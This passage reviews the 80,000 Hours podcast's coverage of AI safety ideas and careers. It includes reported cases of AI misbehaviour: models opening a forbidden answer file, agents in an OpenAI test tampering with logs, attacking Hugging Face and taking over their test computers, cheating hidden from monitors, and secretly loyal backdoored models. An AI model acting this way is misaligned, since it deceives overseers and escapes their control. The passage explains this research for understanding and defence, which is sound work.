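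This aim was broader than the career advice that had led Wiblin to start recording interviews. It required more episodes and formats, possibly including the debates he had once been too nervous to host. The hosts had been doing most of the research, planning and publicity themselves, and the team wanted to hire people to take on much of it.

According to its *Half-year update* for late 2025, 80,000 Hours had 50 staff, seven of them on the podcast. It expected the podcast team to reach ten, with two new hosts, a content specialist, a creative producer and two long-time contractors joining the permanent staff. A few years earlier, Wiblin and Harris had made the show with two colleagues.

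Since late 2024, the team had planned interviews for video first, increasingly with YouTube in mind. The explainers took this approach further. The first of the 2026 series was Wiblin's 25-minute account of what had happened to AGI forecasts, which he recorded on 29 January and released on 10 February. Interviews from the same period took much longer, with Ajeya Cotra's released four months after recording and David Duvenaud's after five.

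By November, the show could release a recording within a week. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. On 9 November, Rodriguez recorded an explainer about METR's heavily redacted report, and 80,000 Hours released the explainer three days later. Wiblin's explainer on what the newly elected Congress might do about AI came out a week after he recorded it.

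Wiblin had been wary of topical episodes but made an exception for COVID because he thought it was perhaps the biggest news story of his life. The staff of 80,000 Hours presumably now think the same about AI, though the show's focus on AI has no obvious end date, whereas COVID dominated the schedule for months.

Episodes produced quickly can also soon go out of date. Rodriguez recorded one on China's AI industry on 4 November, and when it came out six days later, the team had to open it with an update.

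In the explainers, listeners also rely on the host's judgment rather than a guest's, because the host does the summarising that Wiblin had hoped to avoid when he started the podcast. An explainer is much easier to follow than a four-hour interview, and Rodriguez spent about three minutes of her METR episode on whether METR could be wrong. But nobody from METR was there to correct her if she misunderstood the report.

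On 24 November 2026, the eight newest items on 80,000 Hours' Apple Podcasts page were all about AI, and all had video. Only one, Tom Reed's conversation with Julian Gewirtz, was a new interview by one of the hosts. Three were explainers, and the other four were an edited set of lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the Karnofsky rerun, the *NonZero* cross-post and a trailer for the crash course.

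The eight items cover less than three weeks, an unusual period when Americans had just elected a new Congress and the team was rereleasing old interviews in response to recent events in AI. Between the end of March and early August, about half of the 20 items on the feed were conversations with guests. One or two of those conversations, and some of the other items, weren't mainly about AI.

The podcast's web page now focuses more narrowly on AI. 80,000 Hours has replaced the older text about pressing problems in general with a promise of interviews with "the people shaping AI", including sceptics. It describes itself there as a nonprofit that exists to answer one question about the risks from AI: "what can you do about it?" Newcomers to the podcast's page now see a message about AI, whereas in April 2025 Bowerman had expected newcomers to the main website to see a general message about careers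 first.

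## What ideas about AI has the show explained?

In October 2018, when most of the show's guests still worked on other problems, Wiblin released his longest interview yet, almost four hours with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. They discussed how people could stay in charge of AI systems that knew more than they did. In 80,000 Hours' notes to the episode, Wiblin said the interview was now the main thing he would recommend to anyone who wanted to understand the problem and help.

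### AI that helps people check AI

In one of Christiano's examples, an AI proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People could either approve the design and see what happens, or reject whatever they don't understand and permanently give up much of what AI might do for them.

He wanted to give the people doing the checking help from AI. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Someone who could never find the flaw in the accelerator design may still recognise it once a rival AI has pointed it out. Another method is amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes them to AI assistants and combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly, and it becomes the assistant in the next round. If all goes well, the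 checkers improve as fast as the systems they check.

Both methods assume that people can build large judgements out of small ones. When Christiano returned to the show the following year, in Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019), he called this a hope and said he was keen on experiments with people to find out where it held. His team at OpenAI had spent much of the year scaling up language models so that it could start testing the methods properly.

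By then he thought an AI mostly needed to respect people's short-term wishes well enough to keep them informed and able to change course. Six years earlier, he had thought it would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term.

Wiblin warned listeners that this second episode was heavy on jargon and suggested starting with the first. He and his guest had also recorded a section on decision theory, but he judged it "more or less a trainwreck" and left it out, providing a link for curious listeners.

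A simpler question puzzled one listener to the 2018 interview, who couldn't see how OpenAI's plan dealt with competitors who took less care. In the same way, a company can build a much safer car, but the roads are hardly any safer if few people buy it.

The competitors did at least adopt a version of the idea. Every major AI company now plans to use AI to work out how to make AI safe, according to 80,000 Hours' notes to Ajeya Cotra's 2026 interview. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei, discussed the companies' plans with Tom Reed in June 2026. He thought the plans could work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would, and he expected a crucial change as models moved beyond human intelligence. Christiano said in November that nobody had yet shown that weaker models can reliably supervise stronger ones, according to Antena 3's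 *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

### Training for high scores

Christiano said this in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety. He gave the lectures in Toronto over three evenings from 9 November, and the show carried all three about two weeks later. By then he led the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself.

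Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In the lectures, which the show released as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that the danger, too, begins with training models to score well.

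Companies give a model a task, score the result and adjust the model so that it scores higher next time. Christiano thinks this produces models that aim for high scores rather than for doing the task. When a task is hard, faking success is easier than achieving it. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but sometimes the model then learns to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) describes a small example in which the company Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Because ordinary training rewarded success, the models learned to open it almost every time.

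Christiano's large example is the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents. According to Christiano, the agents cheated to get a good mark, tampered with logs, attacked Hugging Face, and ended up in control of the computers running their own test. He thinks an attempt to take over the world would follow almost the same course. But these agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

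He said any estimate of the odds was a subjective opinion, and that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go that fast, but he still called it exceptionally high. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

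Wiblin was less careful in his introduction. He said the risk was perhaps as high as 50% without significant extra precautions, and then spoke of driving it "down from 50%", as though Christiano had given that figure as his estimate of the current risk rather than of the risk in an all-out race. Wiblin also told listeners that their children's lives might be at risk and begged those who weren't yet acting on AI to start.

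These were lectures with no interviewer, so Christiano raised the objections himself. Two of them are that a shortage of computing power will slow things down and that AI's recent results in mathematics won't carry over to messier work. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) gives part of his reply. He agreed that AI research is messier than maths and needs more computing power, but said companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, and admitted that the data behind this deserved little confidence.

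Christiano wants companies to slow down now, disclose more about their systems, and meet a shared safety standard that outsiders can verify. He wants new laws and international agreements to follow. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) explains one reason for the urgency. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that it would leak. Companies therefore need better security before they can safely stop.

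Zvi also remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. But the difference in timing is large. The 2018 interview covered why Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, and eight years later he says there is meaningful risk within six to 12 months. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of success of his own Alignment Research Center closer to 10% than to 50%.

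### Looking inside the model

If models can learn to cheat secretly, developers can infer little from good behaviour in a test. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tries to find out what models are doing internally, and his 2025 interview is probably the show's most thorough introduction to this research.

Nanda begins by explaining that nobody designs a modern AI system in detail. Developers take a flexible network, feed it an enormous amount of data and nudge it trillions of times towards better answers. This produces a model with billions of numbers, called parameters. When the model works on a question, it produces more numbers for its intermediate steps, called activations. Researchers can see all these numbers but don't know what they mean. Nanda compares studying these systems to biology, because evolution also produced complicated things that weren't designed to be understandable.

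Nanda used to think researchers might eventually understand everything important in a large model. Earlier researchers had found parts of image models that detected curves, and others that responded to anything connected with Donald Trump. Nanda himself studied a small model that had learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic people do on a clock face, and worked out that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break patterns into waves. In 80,000 Hours' transcript, he says the ambition to understand everything important "just hasn't worked out very well".

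But partial understanding has been useful. In one experiment, a team at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several groups of researchers to find it. Some groups had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to separate a model's activations into recognisable concepts. Most groups found the goal, and one with the tool won easily. Its member in New York had finished before his colleagues on the Pacific coast started work.

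In another, researchers found chess problems that DeepMind's AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't, and used them to teach the grandmasters a concept AlphaZero had learned on its own. Nanda warned against making too much of this, because it was the only case he knew of in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from an AI, and it had taken a lot of work.

His favourite tool, the probe, is much simpler. It is a small statistical test that developers train on a model's activations, using examples with and without a given concept. It can then check for that concept each time the model runs, with almost no extra computation. Wiblin had read that probes detected harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. Nanda said this was technically true but would impress people more than it should.

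The probes in that study detected harmful intent in the user, not in the model. Users had disguised their requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with requests it would normally refuse. Nanda's team found that the jailbroken models still internally represented the requests as harmful but no longer refused them. A probe could therefore detect harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse. Nobody had yet tried very hard to fool the probes, though, and Nanda said the crucial question was how well they would work once people did.

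He also conceded that interpretability can't guarantee that a model isn't deceiving anyone, because researchers will always leave some of the model unexplained, and the deception might be in that part. He doesn't think any other method can guarantee it either, and compares such a guarantee to promising that a particular person will never betray you. He wants researchers to give up on certainty, work on the most important practical questions and combine several imperfect checks. In his summary of the episode, Wiblin suggests aiming to detect 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time.

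In November 2026 Goodfire announced that it had used probes during training to penalise a model when its activations suggested cheating. It said this sharply reduced the cheating, but the models it tested were roughly 1/300th the size of the leading ones. If Christiano is right about what models learn from penalties, a larger model might learn to cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect, and developers would then lose one of their better tools for detecting cheating.

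### AI without morals of its own

In February 2026, the show released an interview with Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long held the most pessimistic view of AI. Wiblin opened by saying that the show had discussed AI risk since 2017 but had never had a forthright presentation of MIRI's position. The gap is surprising, since many other guests had been agreeing or disagreeing with that position for years.

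In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Harms first argues that intelligence doesn't make a system moral, so a very capable one could pursue almost any goal. Harms thinks people expect otherwise because they themselves came to care about more people as they grew up, but an AI isn't a growing human.

The second idea is that certain things help with almost any goal. People who want to grow coffee, become famous or end factory farming could all use money. Similarly, whatever an AI's goals are, it will have a reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep those goals unchanged. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, objects that AI didn't evolve and so has no survival instinct. Harms answered that an AI without one would still have a reason to stay on if it couldn't finish its job after being switched off.

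Engineers learned to build aeroplanes by crashing them and redesigning them, but AI developers can't learn that way if the first bad mistake kills everyone. Developers also don't know how to give an AI the right goals. Training changes how a model behaves without revealing much about what drives it. Even if developers could control the goals perfectly, people would still have to decide what to ask for, which philosophers have argued about for thousands of years.

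Harms proposes that an AI's only goal should be corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, rather than the good values most developers try to teach it. Bayesian Investor's *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) lists some of what this would involve. The AI would keep side effects small, tell the user about problems they would want to know about, shut down when ordered to, and stay within the job it had been given. For example, if the user would prefer that people in another country didn't die of malaria, the AI should be slow to conclude that the user wants it to fix that.

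Harms wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal. According to 80,000 Hours' notes, other researchers have tended to treat it as a limit on an AI that is also trying to make the world good. Such an AI has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't improve the world once it is off. Harms also expects any larger aim, even a decent one, to become distorted when an AI repeatedly redesigns itself.

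Both the case for danger and Harms's work on corrigibility are open to doubt. Wiblin said that some of the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Harms's MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, hadn't yet fully persuaded him, and he called the book "kind of a series of analogies". Harms has tried to define corrigibility with an equation, roughly the power an AI gives people multiplied by how little it otherwise disturbs, but he considers the result close but still wrong. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who shares Harms's fears, doubted that this research would make a superintelligent AI behave better early enough to matter.

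Harms would much rather nobody built superintelligence for now. But if companies are going to try, he wants researchers to test his idea. When the episode came out, there were essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it, and no AI company was working on it. He asked interested listeners to write to him.

### How bad is the default?

Rohin Shah, who runs AGI safety at Google DeepMind, is less gloomy. In his June 2026 interview, he explained where he disagrees with "doomers". He argued against the view, given at the start of 80,000 Hours' notes, that AI systems will probably end up with catastrophic goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it.

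Shah takes the danger seriously and has made a career of working on it. He disagrees with MIRI largely about whether it is probable. MIRI's argument shows how a capable AI could come to oppose people, but analogies with evolution and aeroplanes don't settle how often training would produce such an AI.

Some evidence came two months after the interview, when Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) described an Anthropic study in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat readily. But it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, and it also refused to escape onto the internet. Outside of tests and hacking, it behaved no worse than the normal version.

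This counts against the simplest fear, that a model which learns to cheat will turn bad in general, but it is only partly comforting. When the researchers told the model that it would be graded and left a grader in plain view, they could get it to do the things it had otherwise refused to do. Earlier work had also supported that fear. In 2025, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to recommend theft and violence.

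Shah's employer is building the technology, which is a reason to treat his optimism with some care. Gizmodo noted an opposite incentive among the pessimists, since some AI safety organisations raise money and urgency helps them do it. It added that it would be cynical to consider only that incentive.

### An AI that answers and doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, agrees with the pessimists that AI with its own goals is dangerous. He would remove those goals by building what he calls Scientist AI, which is meant only to answer questions honestly, whereas Harms's AI would do what its operators tell it.

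Today's chatbots are trained first to imitate what people write, and then to give answers that people like. Neither step trains them to say what is true. Bengio would train a system to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the evidence. When it reads someone's claim, it should accept only that the person made the claim, and estimate separately whether the claim is true. A system that isn't pursuing any goal has no reason to distort its answers.

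Developers could then use it as a guard. Before another AI took an action, the guard would estimate the action's chance of causing serious harm and block it if the chance was too high.

Someone could turn an honest forecaster into an agent with very little extra work by asking which action is most likely to make them rich, carrying out the answer and asking again. Someone also has to define harm for the guard, which brings back part of the problem that Harms set out to avoid. And companies earn money from AI that does things, so they may not want a guard that often blocks its actions.

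According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio said in the interview that even a 1% chance of disaster was unacceptable to him, so researchers should explore every promising approach, not just his own design.

### Secret loyalties

An obedient AI can be dangerous if the person it obeys wants to do harm. In 2025, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might concentrate power, discussed on the show what a small group could do with an obedient AI.

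In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many people to go along with it. Soldiers could refuse to fire, and officials could refuse to cooperate. If AI does the jobs of soldiers and officials, whoever controls the AI no longer has to persuade people to do them.

A secret loyalty would make this possible without open control. Somebody with access to a model during training, such as a company's chief executive or a foreign spy, could train it to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. The model passes its tests, and other companies and the government start using it. It may also help to train its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. Years later, models from the same family may be running weapons. In an extract in 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon*, Davidson says that somebody could insert such loyalties long before armies automate anything, so checks that begin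 with the first military contract would come too late.

The plan depends on nobody noticing the loyalty for a long time, including the staff who train the model, and on the loyalty surviving repeated retraining. In Nanda's favourite experiment, Anthropic's researchers had to find a hidden goal much like a secret loyalty, and most of the groups found it. But the people who hid it weren't trying to seize a country, and the groups knew there was something to look for.

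Davidson wants companies to audit their models for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. He also wants several institutions to have access to the strongest systems, so that no small group has sole access. Holden Karnofsky later listed security against secret loyalties as a useful project. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was also a guest in 2025, thought that AI systems anyone can download would reduce some of these imbalances of power, though many safety researchers dislike this remedy.

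Harms wants an AI that defers entirely to its operators, which conflicts with Davidson's proposal for an AI that will refuse them if they attempt a coup. An AI that can refuse has a value of its own, which Harms is trying to avoid.

### Does it matter how the models feel?

Kyle Fish works on the welfare of AI models at Anthropic, and in 2025 he told Luisa Rodriguez about some experiments on Claude. In one, researchers left two copies of the model to talk to each other with no set topic. The conversation soon turned to questions about consciousness, and then drifted into what Wiblin, introducing the year's highlights, called "spiritual woo". Rodriguez asked why questions about the copies' own minds came up so early.

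Nobody can directly observe an AI's experience, if it has any, but researchers can study what a model says about itself, which tasks it chooses or avoids, and what it does when left alone. If these agree with one another across many tests, they might be signs of something worth protecting.

Claude learned to talk from human writing, which contains a great deal about consciousness and a fair amount of mysticism, so it might talk this way whether or not it felt anything. Some critics think researchers know too little for such tests to be worth running, but Fish thinks they should start now because they have so much to learn about how to run them.

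The difficulty remains when researchers look inside the model. The show's later interview with the philosopher Robert Long discusses a finding that asking Claude what it is like to be itself activates neurons associated with pretending to be happy. The finding sounds sad because of that label, which came from the researchers. The same neurons presumably respond when Claude writes a short story about a miserable party guest. The finding may show only that Claude has connected the question with a familiar kind of human answer.

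Fish favours experiments and cheap precautions that a company could reverse if they proved unnecessary. He isn't asking anyone to treat Claude as a person. Karnofsky's list also includes company policies on model welfare, so the subject now concerns companies as well as philosophers.

### Did the episodes change anyone's research?

No known paper, grant or research project credits one of these interviews with starting it. This doesn't prove much, since researchers usually cite the paper they read and not the podcast that led them to it. In each case, the guest's idea was in circulation before the interview, which is more informative than the lack of credit.

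The page for the show's interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) already linked to Christiano's blog and his paper on learning from human preferences. Bayesian Investor explained Harms's proposal 14 months before Harms came on the show. Bengio had founded a nonprofit in 2025 to develop his design.

Christiano gave a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) more than three years before the Hinton Lectures. 80,000 Hours released its edited version of the lectures after newspapers in several countries had reported on them and Christiano had defended them on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*.

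The show has helped spread these ideas, partly by repeating them. It rebroadcast Christiano's first interview, and in April 2021 included it among ten episodes that introduced effective altruism (80,000 Hours, *Dr Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, 2021). The current crash course teaches newcomers why training encourages models to lie, why superintelligent AI might be hard to reconcile with democracy, and how to think about AI consciousness.

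Listeners also pass the material on. One copied passages from the transcript into *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* on the discussion site Tildes, including the passage in which Nanda gives up on full understanding. Somebody else quoted an earlier Cotra interview in an online argument about which rules an AI would learn most easily. People can still quote a transcript years later, which is harder with a video.

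The show may also influence researchers by putting one guest's claims to another. In 2019 Wiblin asked Christiano to respond to what Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind had said on the show a few months earlier. Christiano thought that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had been moving closer together on long-term safety, but he didn't attribute this to the podcast.

Harms's interview offers the best chance of finding a direct effect. Wiblin wrote in his notes that almost nobody had tested the idea. He also passed on Harms's request for collaborators and gave an address for replies. Harms could count the people who wrote to him, ask how they had heard of the idea, and find out which of them later ran an experiment.

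## Which careers does the show recommend?

In 2018 the show's advice on AI careers was mainly for people who could already program. By 2026 its hosts were also appealing to accountants, lawyers, campaigners and AI company staff, and telling many newcomers they could be doing useful work within months.

### Six weeks instead of six years

80,000 Hours released two episodes in 2018 on getting into AI safety. In the first, released in March, Jan Leike discussed how to become a researcher in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The second, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), came out on 2 November and featured two engineers, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI and Catherine Olsson of Google Brain, who had both left PhDs and thought other people could follow them.

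Ziegler wanted to be a research engineer, who turns researchers' ideas into working prototypes. He took a list of 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. He read one or two a day and rebuilt a handful of the systems they described, filling gaps in his statistics and linear algebra as he hit them. Some days he spent 12 hours writing and debugging code. After six weeks of this he got the job at OpenAI, whereas his PhD might have taken six years.

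Olsson suggested more gradual steps for people who couldn't drop everything. A software engineer could take a statistics class, do some data science in their current job, or take an ordinary engineering job at an organisation that does machine learning. She also wrote 80,000 Hours' step-by-step guide to go with the episode, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). Some safety teams wanted to hire more engineers at the time.

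Wiblin warned listeners with little interest in AI, PhDs or software engineering that the episode might be too detailed for them. He also mentioned a grant programme that might cover living costs for anyone who wanted to retrain but had no savings.

Ziegler's six weeks make the change sound easier than it was. He already had most of the background from a computer science degree at MIT and the start of a machine learning PhD at Stanford. He was also on the show because his plan had worked, and the episode included no one who had tried the same thing and failed.

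Olsson's other advice is still good. She said the groups using the name "AI safety" did completely different kinds of work, so newcomers had to decide what they thought was important before they could tell which skills to learn.

Engineers are still in demand. Rohin Shah said on the show in 2026 that his safety team at Google DeepMind was no longer short of ideas. According to Wiblin, the hard part was getting an obviously useful idea into Gemini, Google's AI model, where hundreds of constraints interact and one change can affect the rest unpredictably. Shah therefore needed more software engineering, relative to research, than before.

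### Karnofsky's 39 projects

Holden Karnofsky recalls ending a series of blog posts, which argued that this could be the most important century in history, with a "call to vigilance" because he had no actions to suggest. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says people can now join an organisation, get a manager, work on a defined problem and find out whether they solved it.

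80,000 Hours counts 39 projects on his list, which he says includes only those he happened to know about. The projects fall into roughly seven groups.

| Area | Examples | Who might do them |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Making models cheat less; training deceptive models in order to study them | Machine learning engineers |
| Testing | Finding out whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is | Engineers, experimental scientists |
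| Security | Stopping people or AI systems from planting secret loyalties in new models | Security engineers |
| Rules for models | Deciding when a model should obey its user | Lawyers, philosophers, policy staff |
| Public information | Measuring and forecasting what AI can do | Statisticians, forecasters, writers |
| Welfare and relationships | Letting models end conversations; tracking how attached people become to them | Social scientists, policy staff |
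| Pandemics | Developing and stockpiling better masks | Engineers, manufacturers, logistics staff |

Karnofsky doesn't match skills to projects, so the last column is an inference from what the work involves. Three examples show how different the jobs can be.

The first is about cheating. Suppose a model asked to write an app hard-codes the expected answers so that the app appears to work. During training, an engineer can tell the model that this is fine and that only technically completing the task matters. In normal use, the model gets the opposite instructions. The hope is that it doesn't learn to cheat against instructions, because in training it was doing what it had been told. Karnofsky said this apparently works to some extent. The engineer needs to be able to train models, write tests that catch the cheating and compare the results. Christiano warns that the model might just hide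 its cheating better, though Karnofsky thought the models of 2025 were clumsy enough for researchers to put some limits on that worry.

A security engineer might work on preventing AI systems from tampering with a company's research. If these systems do most of the research, they could sabotage it or plant secret loyalties in the next models. The engineer would design a working environment that makes this difficult, see how much it slows everyone down, and then ask colleagues to break it. Karnofsky had come to think that preventing such tampering might matter even more than preventing the theft of models.

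For the third project, which needs no machine learning, Karnofsky wants somebody to track how many people say they are in love with an AI or have a close friendship with one. If 1% or 10% of the population were completely loyal to an AI companion, he said, humans would be in a much worse position to stay in charge. The project needs someone who can design surveys and repeat them over the years, and later people who can turn the results into policy. Wiblin doubted that companions would cause so much harm, but he thought mainstream funders might pay for the research because so many people were unhappy with how social media had turned out.

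Karnofsky suggests choosing among jobs like these by comparing several that could plausibly be the best, then picking the one you would enjoy and do well. He thinks that beyond a certain point, estimates of impact are too noisy to help. It scares him when people force themselves into jobs they hate because the jobs look important in theory. He also advises looking first at organisations with many openings, perhaps favouring nonprofits a little so that companies don't crowd them out.

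### Planning a career without knowing the date

The AI crash course now ends with an episode on concrete projects and a career interview with Benjamin Todd. Todd recorded an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026, and it came out the same week as his book of career advice. In the interview, he describes three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress.

He doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest date. Qureshi explains in her summary that a senior government official and a new graduate have very different amounts of influence, so they should weigh the urgency of the risks against the stage of their careers. If AGI arrives by 2029, the official is probably in their most useful years now. The graduate may not be able to do much by then, and could reasonably spend a few years building skills that would matter more the longer AGI takes.

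Todd has a months-long plan for people who want to move quickly. He advises them to read 80,000 Hours' 11 recommended articles on AI, take a course from the training organisation BlueDot, and decide whether they are better suited to running organisations, communications and policy, or technical research. He then suggests asking people at places they would like to work what they could do in the next three months to become the best candidate. He also recommends applying widely and producing a piece of work to show employers.

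Ziegler had done much the same in 2018, practising the job until he could show he could do it. But Todd is speaking to far more people. He compares the arrival of advanced AI to the Industrial Revolution happening ten times faster, and says it will create problems for lawyers, historians and economists to work on, as well as engineers. In 80,000 Hours' surveys, many organisations said they were short of operations staff, such as people to hire, manage or keep the accounts. Todd thinks people without an AI background can get into operations, communications or policy jobs in a couple of months.

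AI might soon do these jobs too, but Todd says that automating part of a job often increases demand for the people who do it. Radiologists spend about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that reads scans makes them perhaps 20% or 30% more productive, and hospitals have kept hiring them. Cash machines halved the staff each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew for 20 years until smartphones reduced it.

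He recommends skills that are hard for AI or that make AI more useful, especially in fields such as healthcare, where people would buy much more if prices fell. He thinks a student who could become a consultant would do better to find office work that depends on social skills or messy judgements than to retrain as a plumber, because the gap in pay is still large and may take a long time to close.

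People who keep their current jobs can still donate, spread ideas or build political support. Todd's example for donors is METR, which has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. More money could help METR hire, but the staff shortage is at least as good a reason to apply for a job there. Todd thinks even correcting misconceptions on social media is useful, whereas Karnofsky doubted that more public discussion of the risks would achieve much.

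### The appeals of autumn 2026

In late November 2026, a career review of AI safety work in national security was second on a page of new releases, just below 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*. According to the review, people inside the US defence establishment can influence what the government buys, and therefore what AI companies build. Many of the jobs require less technical skill than people expect, but most require American citizenship, much of the work is secret, and entry is slow. The review also warns that employees may lend legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI.

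In his explainer of 13 November on the new Congress, Wiblin called on people to work at CAISSI, the US government's main AI agency, if they understand how companies train the most advanced models. The agency would probably be responsible for regulating AI, but has only about $15 million a year. According to 80,000 Hours, Britain spends about 50 times as much on its equivalent, relative to the size of its economy. Wiblin wanted Congress to increase CAISSI's funding through bills it has to pass anyway.

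Most people with this knowledge presumably work at AI companies. A small agency would struggle to match those companies' pay, so his appeal depends on Congress providing more money or people accepting a large pay cut.

This was a change from the Karnofsky interview, which the show re-released three days after Wiblin's explainer. In 2025 Karnofsky had said that people were probably putting slightly too much effort into federal policy, because Washington wasn't very receptive. He acknowledged that this might change. By November 2026 AI had been an issue in a congressional election, but newcomers who started with the rerun would still have heard the older advice.

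Karnofsky also thought starting organisations mattered less than it had five years earlier, because there were now plenty of good places to work. But in an interview that 80,000 Hours released in autumn 2026, Luke Muehlhauser said most of the institutions needed for advanced AI don't exist. He wants new organisations to investigate accidents, check companies' safety claims and test whether models lie. He leads grantmaking on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, and says many such projects could get funding if somebody were willing to build them. This advice is useful for experienced managers, but most listeners will need to work for somebody else first.

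In another explainer, Wiblin also recommended a more combative career, arguing that being a "pain in the ass" to AI companies was now a real job. He wanted investigators to uncover misconduct, experts to explain it to journalists and politicians, and campaigners to draw attention to it. He thought past efforts had achieved a surprising amount given how little work went into them.

80,000 Hours has to be careful about how involved it gets in politics. When it advertised that autumn for its first senior in-house lawyer, it said some of its most ambitious plans depended on how much policy work a British charity may do.

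### Should anyone work at an AI company?

Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, says some ways of reducing risk are open only to a leading AI company. It can develop safety measures on the most powerful models and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy. If its reputation for safety attracts talented staff, competitors may have to become more responsible to hire them. It can also tell the public what its models are doing.

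Karnofsky compares AI safety measures to solar power, which needed years of research before it could compete with coal. Anthropic put a lot of work into developing classifiers, programs that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and then into making them practical. He also says that when Anthropic adopted its policy for managing risk, its security team said it couldn't meet the new standards without more people, and got them.

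Critics reply that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster, which could cancel out the benefits. Karnofsky disagrees with their view that the companies would all like to slow down but don't dare to do it alone. He says too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks, or don't care. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to hire. He expects that AI progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

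Wiblin suggested that the critics might have been right around 2019, when a few companies with anxious leaders dominated the field. He also asked whether some leaders were privately more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky granted that a walkout ten years earlier would have slowed progress more, but he didn't think it would have changed the outcome. He said he would look foolish if everyone turned out to be secretly hoping for a slowdown.

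The show has since given almost the opposite explanation. In an autumn 2026 explainer, Luisa Rodriguez said that the people building AI also think it is moving too fast, and that competition is too strong for companies to slow down on their own. If she is right, coordination is more of a problem than Karnofsky allowed.

By Karnofsky's own account, people who join AI companies for safety reasons speed up AI a little. His argument therefore holds only if their safety work outweighs the extra speed, and his examples don't settle whether it does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread through the whole industry, as he hopes other safety measures will. But some people say it spread because it made AI more useful, and he acknowledges that objection. A technique that makes models both safer and easier to sell can be used as evidence for either side.

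In 2024 the dispute extended to 80,000 Hours' job board. That May, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Leike, the guest from March 2018, had just resigned as head of one of its safety teams, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. In July, Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should stop listing OpenAI's jobs.

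Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer. He had lost confidence in OpenAI too, and had cut its listings to security and direct safety jobs. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody could steal its models. That's a reasonable defence of the security jobs. But 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, and many newcomers will take a listing as a recommendation whatever the staff intend.

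That August, 80,000 Hours published a post on whether to work at a frontier AI company. Its second podcast also ran a reading of 11 anonymous answers to the question of whether to "be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities, or steer clear of them".

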